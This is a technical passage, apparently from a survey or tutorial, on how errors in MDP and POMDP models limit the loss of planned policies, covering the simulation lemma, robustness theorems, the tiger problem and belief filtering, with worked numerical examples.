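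In the room with the echo, the best policy listens forever and earns −20 in both models, so its bracket is zero. The bracket for the chosen policy is 74.2 and the planning error is zero, so the inequality allows a loss of up to 74.2. The actual loss is 34.8. The limit is 39.4 higher because the inequality leaves out the amount by which the chosen policy earns more than the best one in the nominal model.

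### The simulation lemma

The standard way to calculate $\Delta$ is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the agent sees the state. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose also that, from every state, the two models' expected rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$ and their distributions over the next state by at most $\epsilon_T$ in L1 distance. Then for every policy

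$$\left|V^{\pi}_{M} - V^{\pi}_{\hat M}\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof follows the policy for one step in each model. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the two values at any state.

1. The immediate rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$.
2. An L1 distance of $\epsilon_T$ means that the models place at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on different next states. A wrong next state changes the remaining value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this adds at most $\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$ after discounting.
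3. From the next state onwards, the two values again differ by at most $D$, which adds $\gamma D$.
4. Hence $D \le \epsilon_R + \gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma)) + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

The horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because a new error can occur at every step and each error can affect the rest of the run.

This argument overcounts. With $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, it adds 0.01 of misplaced probability at every step, so the total reaches 2 after 200 steps, even though probability cannot exceed 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) avoids this by tracking the overlap between the two models' distributions over states. Two distributions at L1 distance $d$ share $1-d/2$ of their probability. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the existing overlap, so at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ remains after $t$ steps.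 In the example, this lower bound is about 37 percent after 100 steps.

Only probability outside the overlap can earn 1 in one model and 0 in the other because of transition errors. Adding up the discounted amounts, and including reward errors on the overlap, gives

$$\left|V^{\pi}_{M} - V^{\pi}_{\hat M}\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

This bound never exceeds the largest possible value. For small errors it approaches the bound in the original lemma, so no bound that is linear in the errors can be tighter.

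### How much a two percent error can cost

Suppose that the rewards are exactly right, the planner is perfect, and the L1 error in the transitions is at most 0.02. Doubling each bound gives these limits on the loss from using the wrong model's best policy:

| Discount $\gamma$ | Largest possible value | Linear bound on loss | Tight bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
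| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 99.5 |

At a discount of 0.95, if the best policy earns the full 20, the chosen policy earns at least 13.6. At 0.99, the chosen policy might earn almost nothing even if the best policy earns 100.

Lobel and Parr explain the sharp change by treating the error as a change in the discount. Discounting is equivalent to a chance of $1-\gamma$ per step that the rewards stop for good. In the worst case, a transition error of $\epsilon_T$ adds $\epsilon_T/2$ to that chance, so the harm depends on how large the error is relative to $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_T=0.02$, both chances are 0.01, and the error roughly halves the value of a policy that would have earned 100.

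Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is exact for the value of one policy. A simple example shows that the doubled bound is also essentially exact. A machine has two settings, and the discount is 0.99:

- Setting A earns 1 per step. It is safe, but the nominal model gives it a 1 percent chance per step of breaking the machine for good.
- Setting B earns 0.011 per step and has a 1 percent chance per step of breaking the machine. The nominal model instead treats this as a 1 percent chance of a permanent upgrade, after which the machine earns 1 per step.

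The L1 error is 0.02 for each setting. Under the nominal model, A is worth 50.25 and B is worth 50.30, so a perfect planner chooses B. Their true values are 100 for A and about 0.55 for B, so choosing B loses 99.4. A better proof can't lower the bound much unless it uses more information about the problem than the size of the error.

At $\gamma=0.99$, the L1 error must fall to about 0.0005 for the bound to drop to 5 percent of the largest value. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, an estimate from $n$ trials has a typical L1 error of $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, so reaching that accuracy takes more than two million trials of the action in each state.

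The inequality also shows when more planning is no longer worthwhile. At $\gamma=0.95$ and $\epsilon_T=0.02$, reducing the planning error from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the upper bound on total loss only from 6.9 to 6.4.

### From visible states to histories

An agent in a POMDP acts on its history of actions and observations, so the lemma has to be adapted, for example by treating each history as a visible state. Then $\epsilon_T$ has to cover the error in predicting the next observation after every possible history, and those predictions depend on beliefs that the wrong model also distorts. In the room with the echo, the nominal model predicts any single sound correctly, but after one sound it gives a matching second sound a probability of 0.745, when the true probability is 1. The L1 error rises from 0 to 0.51.

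Pairing the history with the hidden state avoids this problem. A policy chooses its action from the history alone, so it chooses the same action in both models whenever the histories agree. The next pair then depends only on the transition and observation probabilities for the current state and action. The pair therefore behaves like the state of an MDP, although the agent observes only the history, so both versions of the lemma apply. Here $\epsilon_T$ is the largest L1 distance, over all states and actions, between the two models' joint distributions of the next state and observation. It is at most the transition error plus the observation error, and the calculation requires no beliefs.

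Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, prove a bound of this kind that also covers continuous states. They compare the probabilities of whole sequences of states, observations and actions, and show that the L1 distance between the two models' sequences grows by at most $\epsilon_T$ per step. If $\pi$ is optimal for the wrong model, and no reward exceeds $\|R\|_\infty$ in absolute size, their Theorem 3.1 gives

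$$V^{*}_{M} - V^{\pi}_{M} \le \frac{2\gamma\,\|R\|_\infty}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sup_{s,a}\left\|T(s,a,\cdot) - \hat T(s,a,\cdot)\right\|_1$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.95 and an error of 0.02, this bound is 15.2, twice the linear bound in the table. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward removes this difference. It changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the loss stays the same, but it halves $\|R\|_\infty$ and lowers the bound to 7.6.

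The theorem assumes that the agent knows the observation probabilities exactly, so it doesn't directly cover an agent that is wrong about how accurately it hears. A designer can make the theorem apply by including the latest observation in the state. The observation probabilities then become transition probabilities, and the agent observes that part of the state without error. Kara and Yüksel also show that, under weaker measures of distance between models, the loss need not vanish as the model approaches the true one. This failure of continuity matters for models learned from data.

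For runs of fixed length, Zheng, Wu and Lin (2018), in *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration*, derive a similar result and calculate how much data it requires. Their theorem guarantees a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps if the rewards and observation probabilities are exact and every transition probability is within $\varepsilon/(2H^2NR_{\max})$ of its true value, where $N$ is the number of states. They were working towards a car that warns its driver of danger, and recorded a driver's hand and steering movements in a simulator. A learning method found six patterns of movement, which became the driver's hidden states.

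With six driver states, ten steps and rewards up to 1, keeping the loss to at most 0.5 requires each estimated probability to be within about 0.0004 of its true value. Reaching that accuracy with 95 percent confidence in each estimate requires about 42 million observed transitions for every state and action, according to the formula that Zheng and colleagues use. Their four recordings contain 56,000 data points in total. They checked the formula at a looser tolerance of 0.01, using 73,777 samples from a known distribution rather than from the driver. The linear fixed-length bound in Lobel and Parr's appendix would reduce the 42 million to about 2.2 million. Both figures assume that the driver's states were observed, but the learning method inferred them.

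### The tiger problem with worse hearing

The tiger problem shows how far these bounds can be from the actual loss. Suppose that the nominal model gives the agent's hearing an accuracy of 0.85, so the agent listens until one side leads by two and then opens the other door. Let the true accuracy be $p$, and let $q=1-p$. Sounds come in pairs that either agree, which ends the listening, or cancel out. The agent therefore listens $2/(p^2+q^2)$ times on average and picks the right door with probability $p^2/(p^2+q^2)$. Its average reward per opening, including the cost of listening, is

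$$\frac{110\,p^2 - 2}{p^2+q^2} - 100$$

| True accuracy | Chance of the right door | Average number of listens | Reward per opening | Value at $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.8% | 2.4 | +6.2 | 33.1 |
| 0.85 | 97.0% | 2.7 | +4.0 | 19.4 |
| 0.80 | 94.1% | 2.9 | +0.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 90.0% | 3.2 | −4.2 | −20.0 |
| 0.70 | 84.5% | 3.4 | −10.5 | −45.7 |

The policy breaks even per opening at an accuracy of about 0.79. At 0.75, opening a door earns −1 on average, the same as listening, so the agent would do just as well never opening one. At 0.70, the agent loses about 10.5 per opening while still believing that it is right 97 percent of the time.

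The best policy at an accuracy of 0.70 waits for a lead of four and is worth −7.7. The agent therefore loses 38.0 by using the wrong model. In the decomposition, this loss is the sum of −27.1 for the optimal-value part, 0 for planning and 65.1 for the fixed-policy part.

The bound is far larger. Changing the accuracy from 0.85 to 0.70 produces an L1 error of 0.30, and the rewards span 110. The tight bound, doubled and scaled to these rewards, allows a loss of 3,257, although no two policies can differ in value by more than 2,200. The bound is loose even when the estimate is good. If the true accuracy is 0.8464 instead of 0.85, a typical error after 10,000 tests, the bound is about 282, but the actual loss is zero because waiting for a lead of two is still the best policy.

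The lemma assumes that a misplaced state can make the agent lose the largest possible reward at every later step. In the tiger problem, however, a misleading sound stops having any effect once the agent opens a door and the round restarts. A designer who knows what form the error takes can therefore learn more from evaluating the policy directly under a range of models, as in the table, than from the lemma. But such a table covers only the errors the designer thought of, and this one has no row for the echo.

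### Guarantees that include learning

So far the size of the model error has been given. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, prove a guarantee that starts from data and ends with the loss in the true environment. Their agent remembers only a *window* containing its last $m$ observations and the actions between them. It learns and plans as follows:

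1. Take random actions for $n$ steps and record what happens.
2. Treat each window as a visible state, and estimate the probability of each next window from how often it followed.
3. Run value iteration on the estimated model, and act on the resulting policy.

The windows aren't true states, because what happens next can depend on older events. Jordan and Kamgarpour deal with this by requiring enough noise to make old information fade. From any state, every action must lead to every state with probability at least $\alpha>0$, and every state must produce every observation with probability at least $\beta>0$. With $\rho=|S|\alpha\beta$ and rewards between −1 and 1, they show that with high probability

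$$V^{*}_{M} - V^{\pi}_{M} \le \frac{3\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\xi$ is the error allowed in each estimated probability, and it must be at least $2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$. The term with $\xi$ accounts for estimation error and for stopping value iteration before it converges. The other term is the loss from ignoring everything before the window, and more data doesn't reduce it.

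In an example with three states, minimum probabilities $\alpha=\beta=0.1$ and a discount of 0.9, values lie between −10 and 10 and $\rho=0.03$. The forgetting term is then $400\times0.97^{m-1}$, which first falls below 1 at a window of $m=198$ steps.

The amount of data that the theorem requires grows exponentially with the window:

$$n \ge \frac{32(2+\xi)^2(m+1)^2}{\alpha^2|S|^2\xi^2}\left(\frac{|A|}{\beta}\right)^{2m}\ln\frac{48\,|A|^{2m+1}|\Omega|^{2m}}{\delta}$$

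With two actions, two observations, 95 percent confidence and the smallest $\xi$ allowed, a window of 198 steps requires about $10^{530}$ steps of data. The loss would then be at most 2.5. Much noisier problems need shorter windows but still require an impractical amount of data. With two states and both minimum probabilities at 0.4, a window of 17 steps is enough, but it still requires about $10^{35}$ steps of data.

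For a fixed window, the data requirement grows as $1/\xi^2$, the same rate as for problems with visible states and better than the $1/\xi^4$ of earlier results. But reducing the loss also requires a longer window. In the three-state example, the longer window raises the exponent from 2 to about 199, so halving the permitted loss multiplies the data requirement by about $10^{60}$.

The estimation part of the bound may also be too small by a factor of up to $|\Omega|$. The proof limits the error in each transition probability separately, but the simulation lemma requires the sum of those errors over all possible next observations. Correcting this wouldn't change how the estimation part depends on $\xi$.

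Short windows can do well in practice, at least in the model that treats windows as states. Jordan and Kamgarpour tested their method on a small problem with two hidden states, in which the agent can probe the state or bet on it. For each window length from one to five, the learned policies approached the best value in that model. For the same problem at a discount of 0.9, the theorem would require a window of about 2,400 steps to bring the forgetting term below 1. Because the plotted values come from the window model, the test doesn't measure the loss in the POMDP itself.

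*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* analyzes an agent that keeps learning while it acts, and bounds its total loss over $n$ steps by four terms. The term for estimating the model and exploring grows as $n^{3/4}$, so its average per step falls as $n^{-1/4}$, and halving that average takes 16 times as many steps. The other three terms depend on the number of particles, the number of simulations and the depth of the search, and don't shrink as data accumulate.

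This guarantee relies on realizability and on similar noise conditions. Only one of the paper's six test problems, a version of the tiger problem in which the tiger sometimes moves at random, meets all of the guarantee's conditions. In that problem, the error from each source fell about as fast as standard theory predicts or faster. For instance, raising the number of particles from 8 to 512 cut the particle error from 0.144 to 0.012. The theorem guarantees only a much slower decrease. For this problem's hearing accuracy of 0.85 and discount of 0.8, its particle term falls as the number of particles to the power $-1/37$, so halving it would take more than 100 billion times as many particles.

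The ordinary tiger problem satisfies neither theorem's conditions, because the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens.

### When no candidate model is right

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, apply the classical theory to agents built on large language models. A separate program updates a belief by Bayes' rule from a given POMDP, and the language model chooses each action from that belief without seeing the history. They prove that the agent's value equals the value of its policy in the belief version of the POMDP. This holds for any policy that depends only on the belief, even a bad one, so the theorem gives no bound on planning error. The theorem applies only to the POMDP given to the program. If the hearing accuracy is 0.85 in that POMDP but really 0.70, a language model that acts optimally on the reported beliefs will earn −45.7 instead of 19.4.

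The program has one check on its model. When it receives an observation to which the model gives zero probability, it logs the event for a human operator, because such an observation shows that the model is wrong. An agent with the wrong hearing accuracy never triggers this check, because its model allows a sound from either side at any time. The echo doesn't trigger it either. The noise conditions in the learning theorems would disable the check entirely, because they require every observation to be possible in every state.

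Some guarantees survive when the model is misspecified, because neither the central inequality nor the simulation lemma assumes realizability. Both compare any two models with the same states, actions and observations, however the designer arrived at the nominal one. Suppose temperature slightly affects how a robot moves, no candidate model includes temperature, and this causes an L1 error of at most 0.01. More data can't remove the error. But with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.95, the loss from planning perfectly in the nominal model is still at most 3.5 out of a possible 20. At a discount of 0.99, the same error allows a loss of up to 66 out of 100.

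For the echo, the inequality holds but is useless, because its bound on the loss is 4,143, nearly twice the largest possible difference between any two policies. Comparing the two models requires a hidden state that records whether the current round has an echo. Given that state, the sound is certain under the true model, while the nominal model still gives the correct side a probability of 0.85. The L1 error is therefore 0.30 in rounds without an echo and 1.70 in rounds with one, and the lemma uses the larger figure.

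The engineer is unlikely to calculate even that. Tests of single sounds in fresh rounds confirm the accuracy of 0.85, which suggests a model error of zero. With that error, the lemma gives a loss of zero, but the agent loses 34.8. The results differ because the lemma requires a limit on the error in every hidden state, whereas the tests measured only an average over rounds with and without an echo.

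## Checking that a small model error means a small loss

The bounds on loss depend on the largest L1 error over all states and actions, and few learning methods control this error. Most make a model's predictions close to the truth, or accurate on average over the training data. A model can meet either standard to any precision and still lead to a large loss.

### Predictions that are close but never equal

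Suppose a robot moves exactly 1 metre per step and its model predicts 1.001 metres. The true and predicted distributions each put all their probability on one point, and the points differ, so the L1 distance between them is 2, the largest possible. A prediction of 1.000001 metres would have the same L1 error, because the L1 distance depends on how much probability two distributions share, not on how far apart their outcomes lie.

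*Weak convergence* takes that distance into account. A sequence of distributions $\mu_n$ converges weakly to $\mu$ if

$$\int f\,d\mu_n \to \int f\,d\mu \quad \text{for every bounded continuous function } f$$

Predictions of $1+1/n$ metres converge weakly to 1 metre because a continuous function changes little when its input changes little. L1 convergence is stricter because it requires the averages of all functions with values between −1 and 1, including those that jump, to converge uniformly.

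Learned models often converge only weakly. Suppose an engineer records $n$ random disturbances to a robot's motion and uses the list as the noise model. If the true distribution is continuous, it gives the recorded values total probability zero, while the model gives them probability one, so the L1 error is 2 however large $n$ is. Kara and Yüksel point out that if the noise has a density, a suitable density estimator, which spreads probability between the recorded values, does converge in L1.

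With finitely many states and actions, weak and L1 convergence are equivalent, so this problem disappears in the limit. On a fine grid it remains in practice, because a deterministic prediction that is one cell off has an L1 error of 2.

### A forecast that stays wrong

Kara and Yüksel show what can go wrong with a tracking problem. An object has a hidden position $x$ between −1 and 1. At each step the agent names a position $u$ and pays $(x-u)^2$. Its observations are pure noise and its actions don't affect the object, but it knows that the object starts at 1. The nominal model differs from the true environment only in what happens at the two ends:

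- In the true environment, an object at 1 or −1 moves next to 1 or −1 with equal probability.
- In the nominal model, it moves next to $1-1/n$ or $-1+1/n$ with equal probability.
- In both, an object anywhere else moves to 0 and stays there.

The best policy is to name 1 at the first step and 0 from then on. In the true environment, the object never leaves the ends, so the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step after the first, for a total of $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 9$ at a discount of 0.9. In the nominal model, the object visits a point just short of an end once and then drops to 0, so the predicted cost is $0.9(1-1/n)^2$. As $n$ grows, the nominal model converges weakly to the true environment, but the predicted cost tends to 0.9. At $n=1000$, the model's error in the next position is only a thousandth, but its predicted cost is about a tenth of the true cost.

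The agent loses nothing, because the same policy is optimal in both the model and the true environment. In the loss decomposition, the optimal-value part tends to −8.1 and the fixed-policy part to 8.1, so they cancel. The forecast would still mislead anyone who used it to decide whether to deploy the agent. The forecast is wrong because the true dynamics are discontinuous at the ends, where even a tiny displacement changes the rest of the trajectory.

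### A choice that stays wrong

In another of Kara and Yüksel's examples, the policy itself fails. The agent starts at position 0 and sees its position $x$, which lies between 0 and 2. It can take action 0, 1 or 2. In the true environment, every action takes it to position 1. Action 2 always has a cost of 3, while actions 0 and 1 have a cost of $x-1$ when $x>1$ and zero otherwise. An agent that never takes action 2 therefore incurs no cost.

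In the nominal model, action 1 takes the agent from 0 to $1-1/n$ and then keeps it there. One optimal policy from 0 in this model is:

- take action 1 at $1-1/n$ or below;
- take action 0 at $1+1/n$ or above;
- take action 2 in the gap between them.

The predicted cost is zero because the agent never enters the gap in the model. In the true environment, its first move lands at position 1, inside the gap, and it incurs a cost of 3 at every later step. At a discount of 0.9, the total is 27. (Kara and Yüksel's formula gives 30 because it also includes a cost of 3 for the first step, when the actual cost is zero.) A more accurate model narrows the gap, but position 1 always stays inside it, so the loss remains 27.

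Nothing in the planner's objective favoured a sensible action at positions that its model never reaches from the start. Kara and Yüksel prove that, under continuity conditions, the loss does go to zero if the policy is optimal in the nominal model from every starting position. Here the nominal model correctly predicts that every action at position 1 leads back to position 1, so a policy that was optimal from there would avoid action 2. An online planner that searched again at position 1 would also avoid it. A planner that stops once its policy is good enough at the initial belief may still choose action 2 there.

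When the state is hidden, noise in the sensors can provide the protection instead. In their 2024 review, Kara and Yüksel give conditions under which the loss goes to zero as the nominal model approaches the truth:

- The nominal transition distributions converge weakly to the true ones, even if the states and actions at which one compares them differ slightly.
- The true transition distribution changes continuously, in the weak sense, with the state and action.
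- Rewards are bounded and continuous, any errors in them also vanish, and the set of actions is compact (for numerical actions, closed and bounded).
- The observation channel is smooth, meaning that a small change in the state changes the distribution of observations by a small L1 distance.

A position sensor with Gaussian noise is smooth. Moving the object by a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation changes the distribution of readings by an L1 distance of 0.008. With an exact sensor, any movement changes it by 2. If the agent in the last example had a noisy sensor, it couldn't tell $1-1/n$ from 1. The policy with the gap would incur the penalty in the nominal model as well, and the planner would reject it. In the tracking problem, the observations are pure noise, so the observation channel is smooth, but the dynamics break the continuity condition.

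*Robustness of Stochastic Optimal Control to Approximate Diffusion Models* (Pradhan and Yüksel, 2022) studies systems with a visible state that moves continuously in time while random disturbances push it in every direction. The disturbances help by smoothing the value function, and the loss again goes to zero as the model approaches the truth.

### Wrong starting beliefs

The same difficulties arise when only the initial belief is wrong. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, give an example with a threshold sensor. An object is at 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and the sensor reports only whether its position is at least 1/2. The agent guesses the position once, and its loss is the squared error. The agent's nominal prior puts the lower position at $1/2-1/n$, just below the threshold.

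The sensor gives the same report in both cases, but under the nominal model it reveals the position, so the agent expects no loss. The best response to that report is to name 3/4, which gives an average loss of 1/16. The agent instead takes the report as proof that the object is at 1 and names 1, which gives an average loss of 1/8, twice the minimum. Moving the nominal position closer to 1/2 doesn't reduce this loss, because the nominal position stays on the wrong side of the threshold.

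A prior can mislead even if the probability it gives to every fixed region converges to the right value. In a second example, the object's position is uniform between 0 and 1, and the sensor reports it exactly half the time and gives a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 otherwise. The nominal prior divides the interval into narrow strips of equal width and spreads its probability evenly over alternate strips. The agent therefore dismisses any reading from an empty strip as noise and gives any other reading a 2/3 chance of being exact, although the true chance is 1/2 for every reading. As the strips become narrower, the agent's mean squared error tends to 2/27, or about 0.074, while the minimum achievable is 0.0625.

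An L1 bound on the prior excludes both cases. If $P$ is the true prior and $\hat P$ the nominal one, Kara and Yüksel prove that the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\,\|R\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl\|P-\hat P\bigr\|_1$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.95 and an L1 error of 0.02 in the prior, the bound on the loss is 0.8. For an error of the same size in the transitions, the bound is 15.2. The bound for priors has only one factor of the horizon because the error enters once, at the start. If the priors converge only weakly, the loss still vanishes in the limit when the channel is smooth, the transitions are continuous and the same conditions on rewards and actions hold.

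### Keeping the belief on track

The bound for priors allows the initial error to last for the whole run, but with filter stability, observations gradually correct it. In their review, Kara and Yüksel give a rate for this correction, based on the overlap between distributions. Let $\delta(T)$ be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and let $\delta(O)$ be the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. At each step, the expected L1 gap between the wrong belief and the right one is at most

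$$\alpha = (1-\delta(T))\,(2-\delta(O))$$

times what it was before. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the gap shrinks geometrically.

For an agent that listens for the tiger with 0.85 accuracy, $\delta(O)$ is 0.30. The tiger stays where it is, so $\delta(T)$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 1.7, which gives no guarantee. If the tiger changed doors with probability 0.3 at every step, $\delta(T)$ would be 0.6 and $\alpha$ would be 0.68. The movement would make the tiger harder to locate, but it would also make old mistakes matter less, and ten steps would reduce the expected gap to about 2 percent of its initial size.

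The review also covers systems in which old information doesn't fade. With finitely many states, beliefs about the next state still converge if the states' observation distributions are linearly independent. The tiger problem satisfies this condition because its two states have observation probabilities of (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85). The result guarantees that errors in the belief are eventually corrected, but it gives no rate.

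Both results require that the wrong belief doesn't rule out anything that might be true. An agent that starts out certain that the tiger is on the left stays certain whatever it hears, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

They also assume correct transition and observation probabilities. If the probabilities are wrong, every update can add error. If each update adds at most $e$ to the expected gap, and a correct update would multiply the gap by at most $\alpha<1$, the long-run expected gap is at most $e/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.68$ and $e=0.05$, that is about 0.16. If $\alpha$ is 1 or more, this argument gives no bound.

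An observation that the model considers impossible stops the calculation, because Bayes' rule would divide by zero. Designers can avoid this by giving every observation a small minimum probability in every state. An observation whose probability equals this minimum in every state leaves the predicted belief unchanged. Kara and Yüksel use such a minimum and a similar condition on the transitions to prove that the gap shrinks geometrically for every sequence of observations, not just on average.

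Particle filters can give the true state zero probability even when the model gives it a positive one. Suppose a machine has a hidden, permanent fault with probability 0.01, and a filter represents the initial belief with 500 random particles. The chance that no particle has the fault is $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7 percent. If the nominal model wrongly puts the probability at 0.001, that chance rises to 61 percent. An exact updater would recover from the same mistake, since four readings that are each nine times as likely with the fault as without it would raise its belief in the fault from 0.001 to 0.87. A filter without a faulty particle stays at zero, because reweighting and copying its particles can't create a state that none of them represents. Adding a few particles from a broad distribution at every step keeps such states available, but also introduces a small deliberate error in the belief.

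### One-step errors of the wrong kind

Practitioners often blame the failures of learned models on compounding. Each predicted state is slightly wrong, the next prediction starts from it, and the errors build up. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the trouble may lie in the one-step error itself. His starting point is a version of the simulation lemma for visible states and known rewards:

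$$\left|V^{\pi}_{M}-V^{\pi}_{\hat M}\right| \le \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl\|T(s,a,\cdot)-\hat T(s,a,\cdot)\bigr\|_1\right]$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, and the expectation is over the states and actions the policy visits in the true environment. Relative to $V_{\max}$, the error grows only linearly with the horizon. Jiang notes that most methods that learn values without a model do no better, and popular ones often do worse.

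The lemma requires a small L1 error, however, which common training methods don't provide. Many deep learning systems predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the real one. That distance can be tiny while the L1 error is 2, the maximum. Jiang cites Talvitie's 2017 finding that models of raw pixels easily generate images the real system could never produce. A model with a small L1 error would rarely do so.

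Minimizing squared error is sensible when nearby states have similar values. Suppose the true dynamics are deterministic, the policy's value in the learned model changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the model's predictions are off by $d$ on average over the states the policy visits. By Jiang's argument, the error in the policy's value is at most $\gamma L d/(1-\gamma)$. For a robot whose value changes by at most 2 per metre, with predictions off by a centimetre on average and a discount of 0.95, this bound is 0.38.

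This condition concerns the value function of the learned model, so a designer can check it without knowing the true environment. It fails in Kara and Yüksel's example with the gap, where the policy's value in the nominal model falls from 0 to −30 between $1-1/n$ and 1.

Some systems train the model to predict only rewards, not observations. Jiang calls the training loss for this the "MuZero loss", after a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, and shows that it can be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one. In a simple example consistent with his figures, an agent enters room A or room C with equal probability. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right gives the reverse. The wrong model predicts that the agent always enters a third room, B, where both directions give a reward of 1/2.

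Training replays recorded actions in each model and compares the predicted rewards with the real ones. The true model draws A or C at random, independently of the recording, so its average squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts a reward of 1/2, and its average squared error is 1/4. Training therefore selects the wrong model even with unlimited data. Under that model, going left in A and right in C has a value of 1/2, but its true value is 1.

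### Why optimisation finds model errors

A model can be accurate for almost every action and still be wrong about the one the planner chooses. In another example from Kara and Yüksel, an agent picks a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and its next position is uniform over an interval of length 1. The interval starts at $u^n$ in the nominal model. In the true environment, it starts at 0 for every $u$ below 1 and at 1 for $u=1$. For any fixed $u$, the L1 error goes to zero as $n$ grows.

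The cost is lowest for an interval that starts at $1/e$, or about 0.37. For every $n$, the planner can find the action $u=e^{-1/n}$, which produces this interval in the nominal model. The L1 error at that action is always 0.74. The predicted cost is 1.1 per step, but the true cost is 1.42. Every other choice below 1 also has a true cost of 1.42, so the agent loses nothing here. But if it also had a reliable option with a cost of 1.2, it would reject that option and incur 1.42.

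Random estimation errors have a similar effect. Suppose a planner compares 100 policies with the same true value, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the highest, whose error averages about 2.5. An interval of ±1.96 around an estimate contains the true value 95 percent of the time for a policy chosen in advance, but only about 8 percent of the time for the policy with the highest estimate.

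If the policies are equally good, the planner gets less than it predicted but loses nothing by its choice. But if those 100 policies have a true value of 0 and the planner can also choose a well-tested policy whose value is known to be 1, it will almost certainly choose one of the untested policies, predicting about 2.5 and getting 0. In practice, policies evaluated in the same model share many of its errors, which reduces the effect, but planners also compare far more than 100 policies.

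The chosen policy may also visit situations that the training data hardly cover. If a situation makes up 1 percent of the data but the policy spends half its time there, any model error in that situation has 50 times as much weight in Jiang's lemma as in the average error over the data.

A *uniform bound* solves the selection problem because it holds for all policies at once, including the one the planner picks. Kara and Yüksel's L1 bound is uniform. However, a uniform bound needs a wider margin. To cover all 100 estimates with 95 percent confidence, the interval has to grow from ±1.96 to about ±3.48.

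*Pessimistic planning* uses such margins to make the choice. The planner subtracts from each policy's estimated value $\hat V^{\pi}$ a margin $m(\pi)$, which is larger for policies that the data say less about, and picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest result. If every estimate is within its margin, then for any other policy $\pi$

$$V^{\hat\pi} \ge \hat V^{\hat\pi}-m(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V^{\pi}-m(\pi) \ge V^{\pi}-2m(\pi)$$

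The loss relative to the best policy is therefore at most twice that policy's margin, however uncertain the other estimates are. In the example, the untested policy with the highest estimate scores about $2.5 - 3.48 \approx -1$, so the planner chooses the well-tested policy, which has a value of 1. Worst-case planning applies the same caution to a set of possible models.

These margins are reliable only if their assumptions hold. In the room with the echo, more tests of single sounds would shrink the margin for the agent's hearing towards zero, but the nominal model would still overestimate the chosen policy's value by 74.2.

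## Learning when no hypothesis matches the environment

Learning only moves probability among the hypotheses an agent starts with. If none of them is right, the agent may be unable to repair its model, even if it keeps learning while it acts and so collects data about the situations its policy leads to. More data can leave it confident in a model that makes it lose reward at every step, and can even make its policy worse.

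### Unknown parameters as hidden state

Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, extended the idea of making the correct model part of the hidden state to models with unknown probabilities. In their *Bayes-adaptive POMDP*, each state contains a state of the original problem and a set of counts, which record how often each transition and observation has occurred. If $\psi_{so}$ is the count for observation $o$ in state $s$, the agent predicts that observation with probability

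$$\Pr(o \mid s) = \frac{\psi_{so}}{\sum_{o'}\psi_{so'}}$$

and each new observation adds one to a count. The initial counts are the agent's prior. The agent doesn't see the state, so it can't be sure which count to raise, and its belief has to cover several possible sets of counts.

Ross and colleagues tried this on the tiger problem with initial counts of five correct and three incorrect sounds for each side, an expected accuracy of 0.625 when the true accuracy is 0.85. After one sound from the left, the agent believes with probability 0.625 that the sound was correct. In that case its count of correct sounds for a tiger on the left is now six. Otherwise, its count of incorrect sounds for a tiger on the right is now four. A second sound from the left raises its belief that the tiger is there to

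$$\frac{\frac58\cdot\frac69}{\frac58\cdot\frac69+\frac38\cdot\frac49} \approx 0.71$$

The new problem is an ordinary POMDP with a known model, but it has infinitely many states. Ross and colleagues proved that a planner can stop raising the counts once they are large, because one more observation then barely changes the probabilities. An optimal policy for the resulting finite problem loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ determines how high the counts must go. For a maximum loss of 1 in the tiger problem with $\gamma=0.95$, their formula caps the total count for each state and action at about 350 million. In their experiments, they instead searched a few steps ahead with a limited number of particles.

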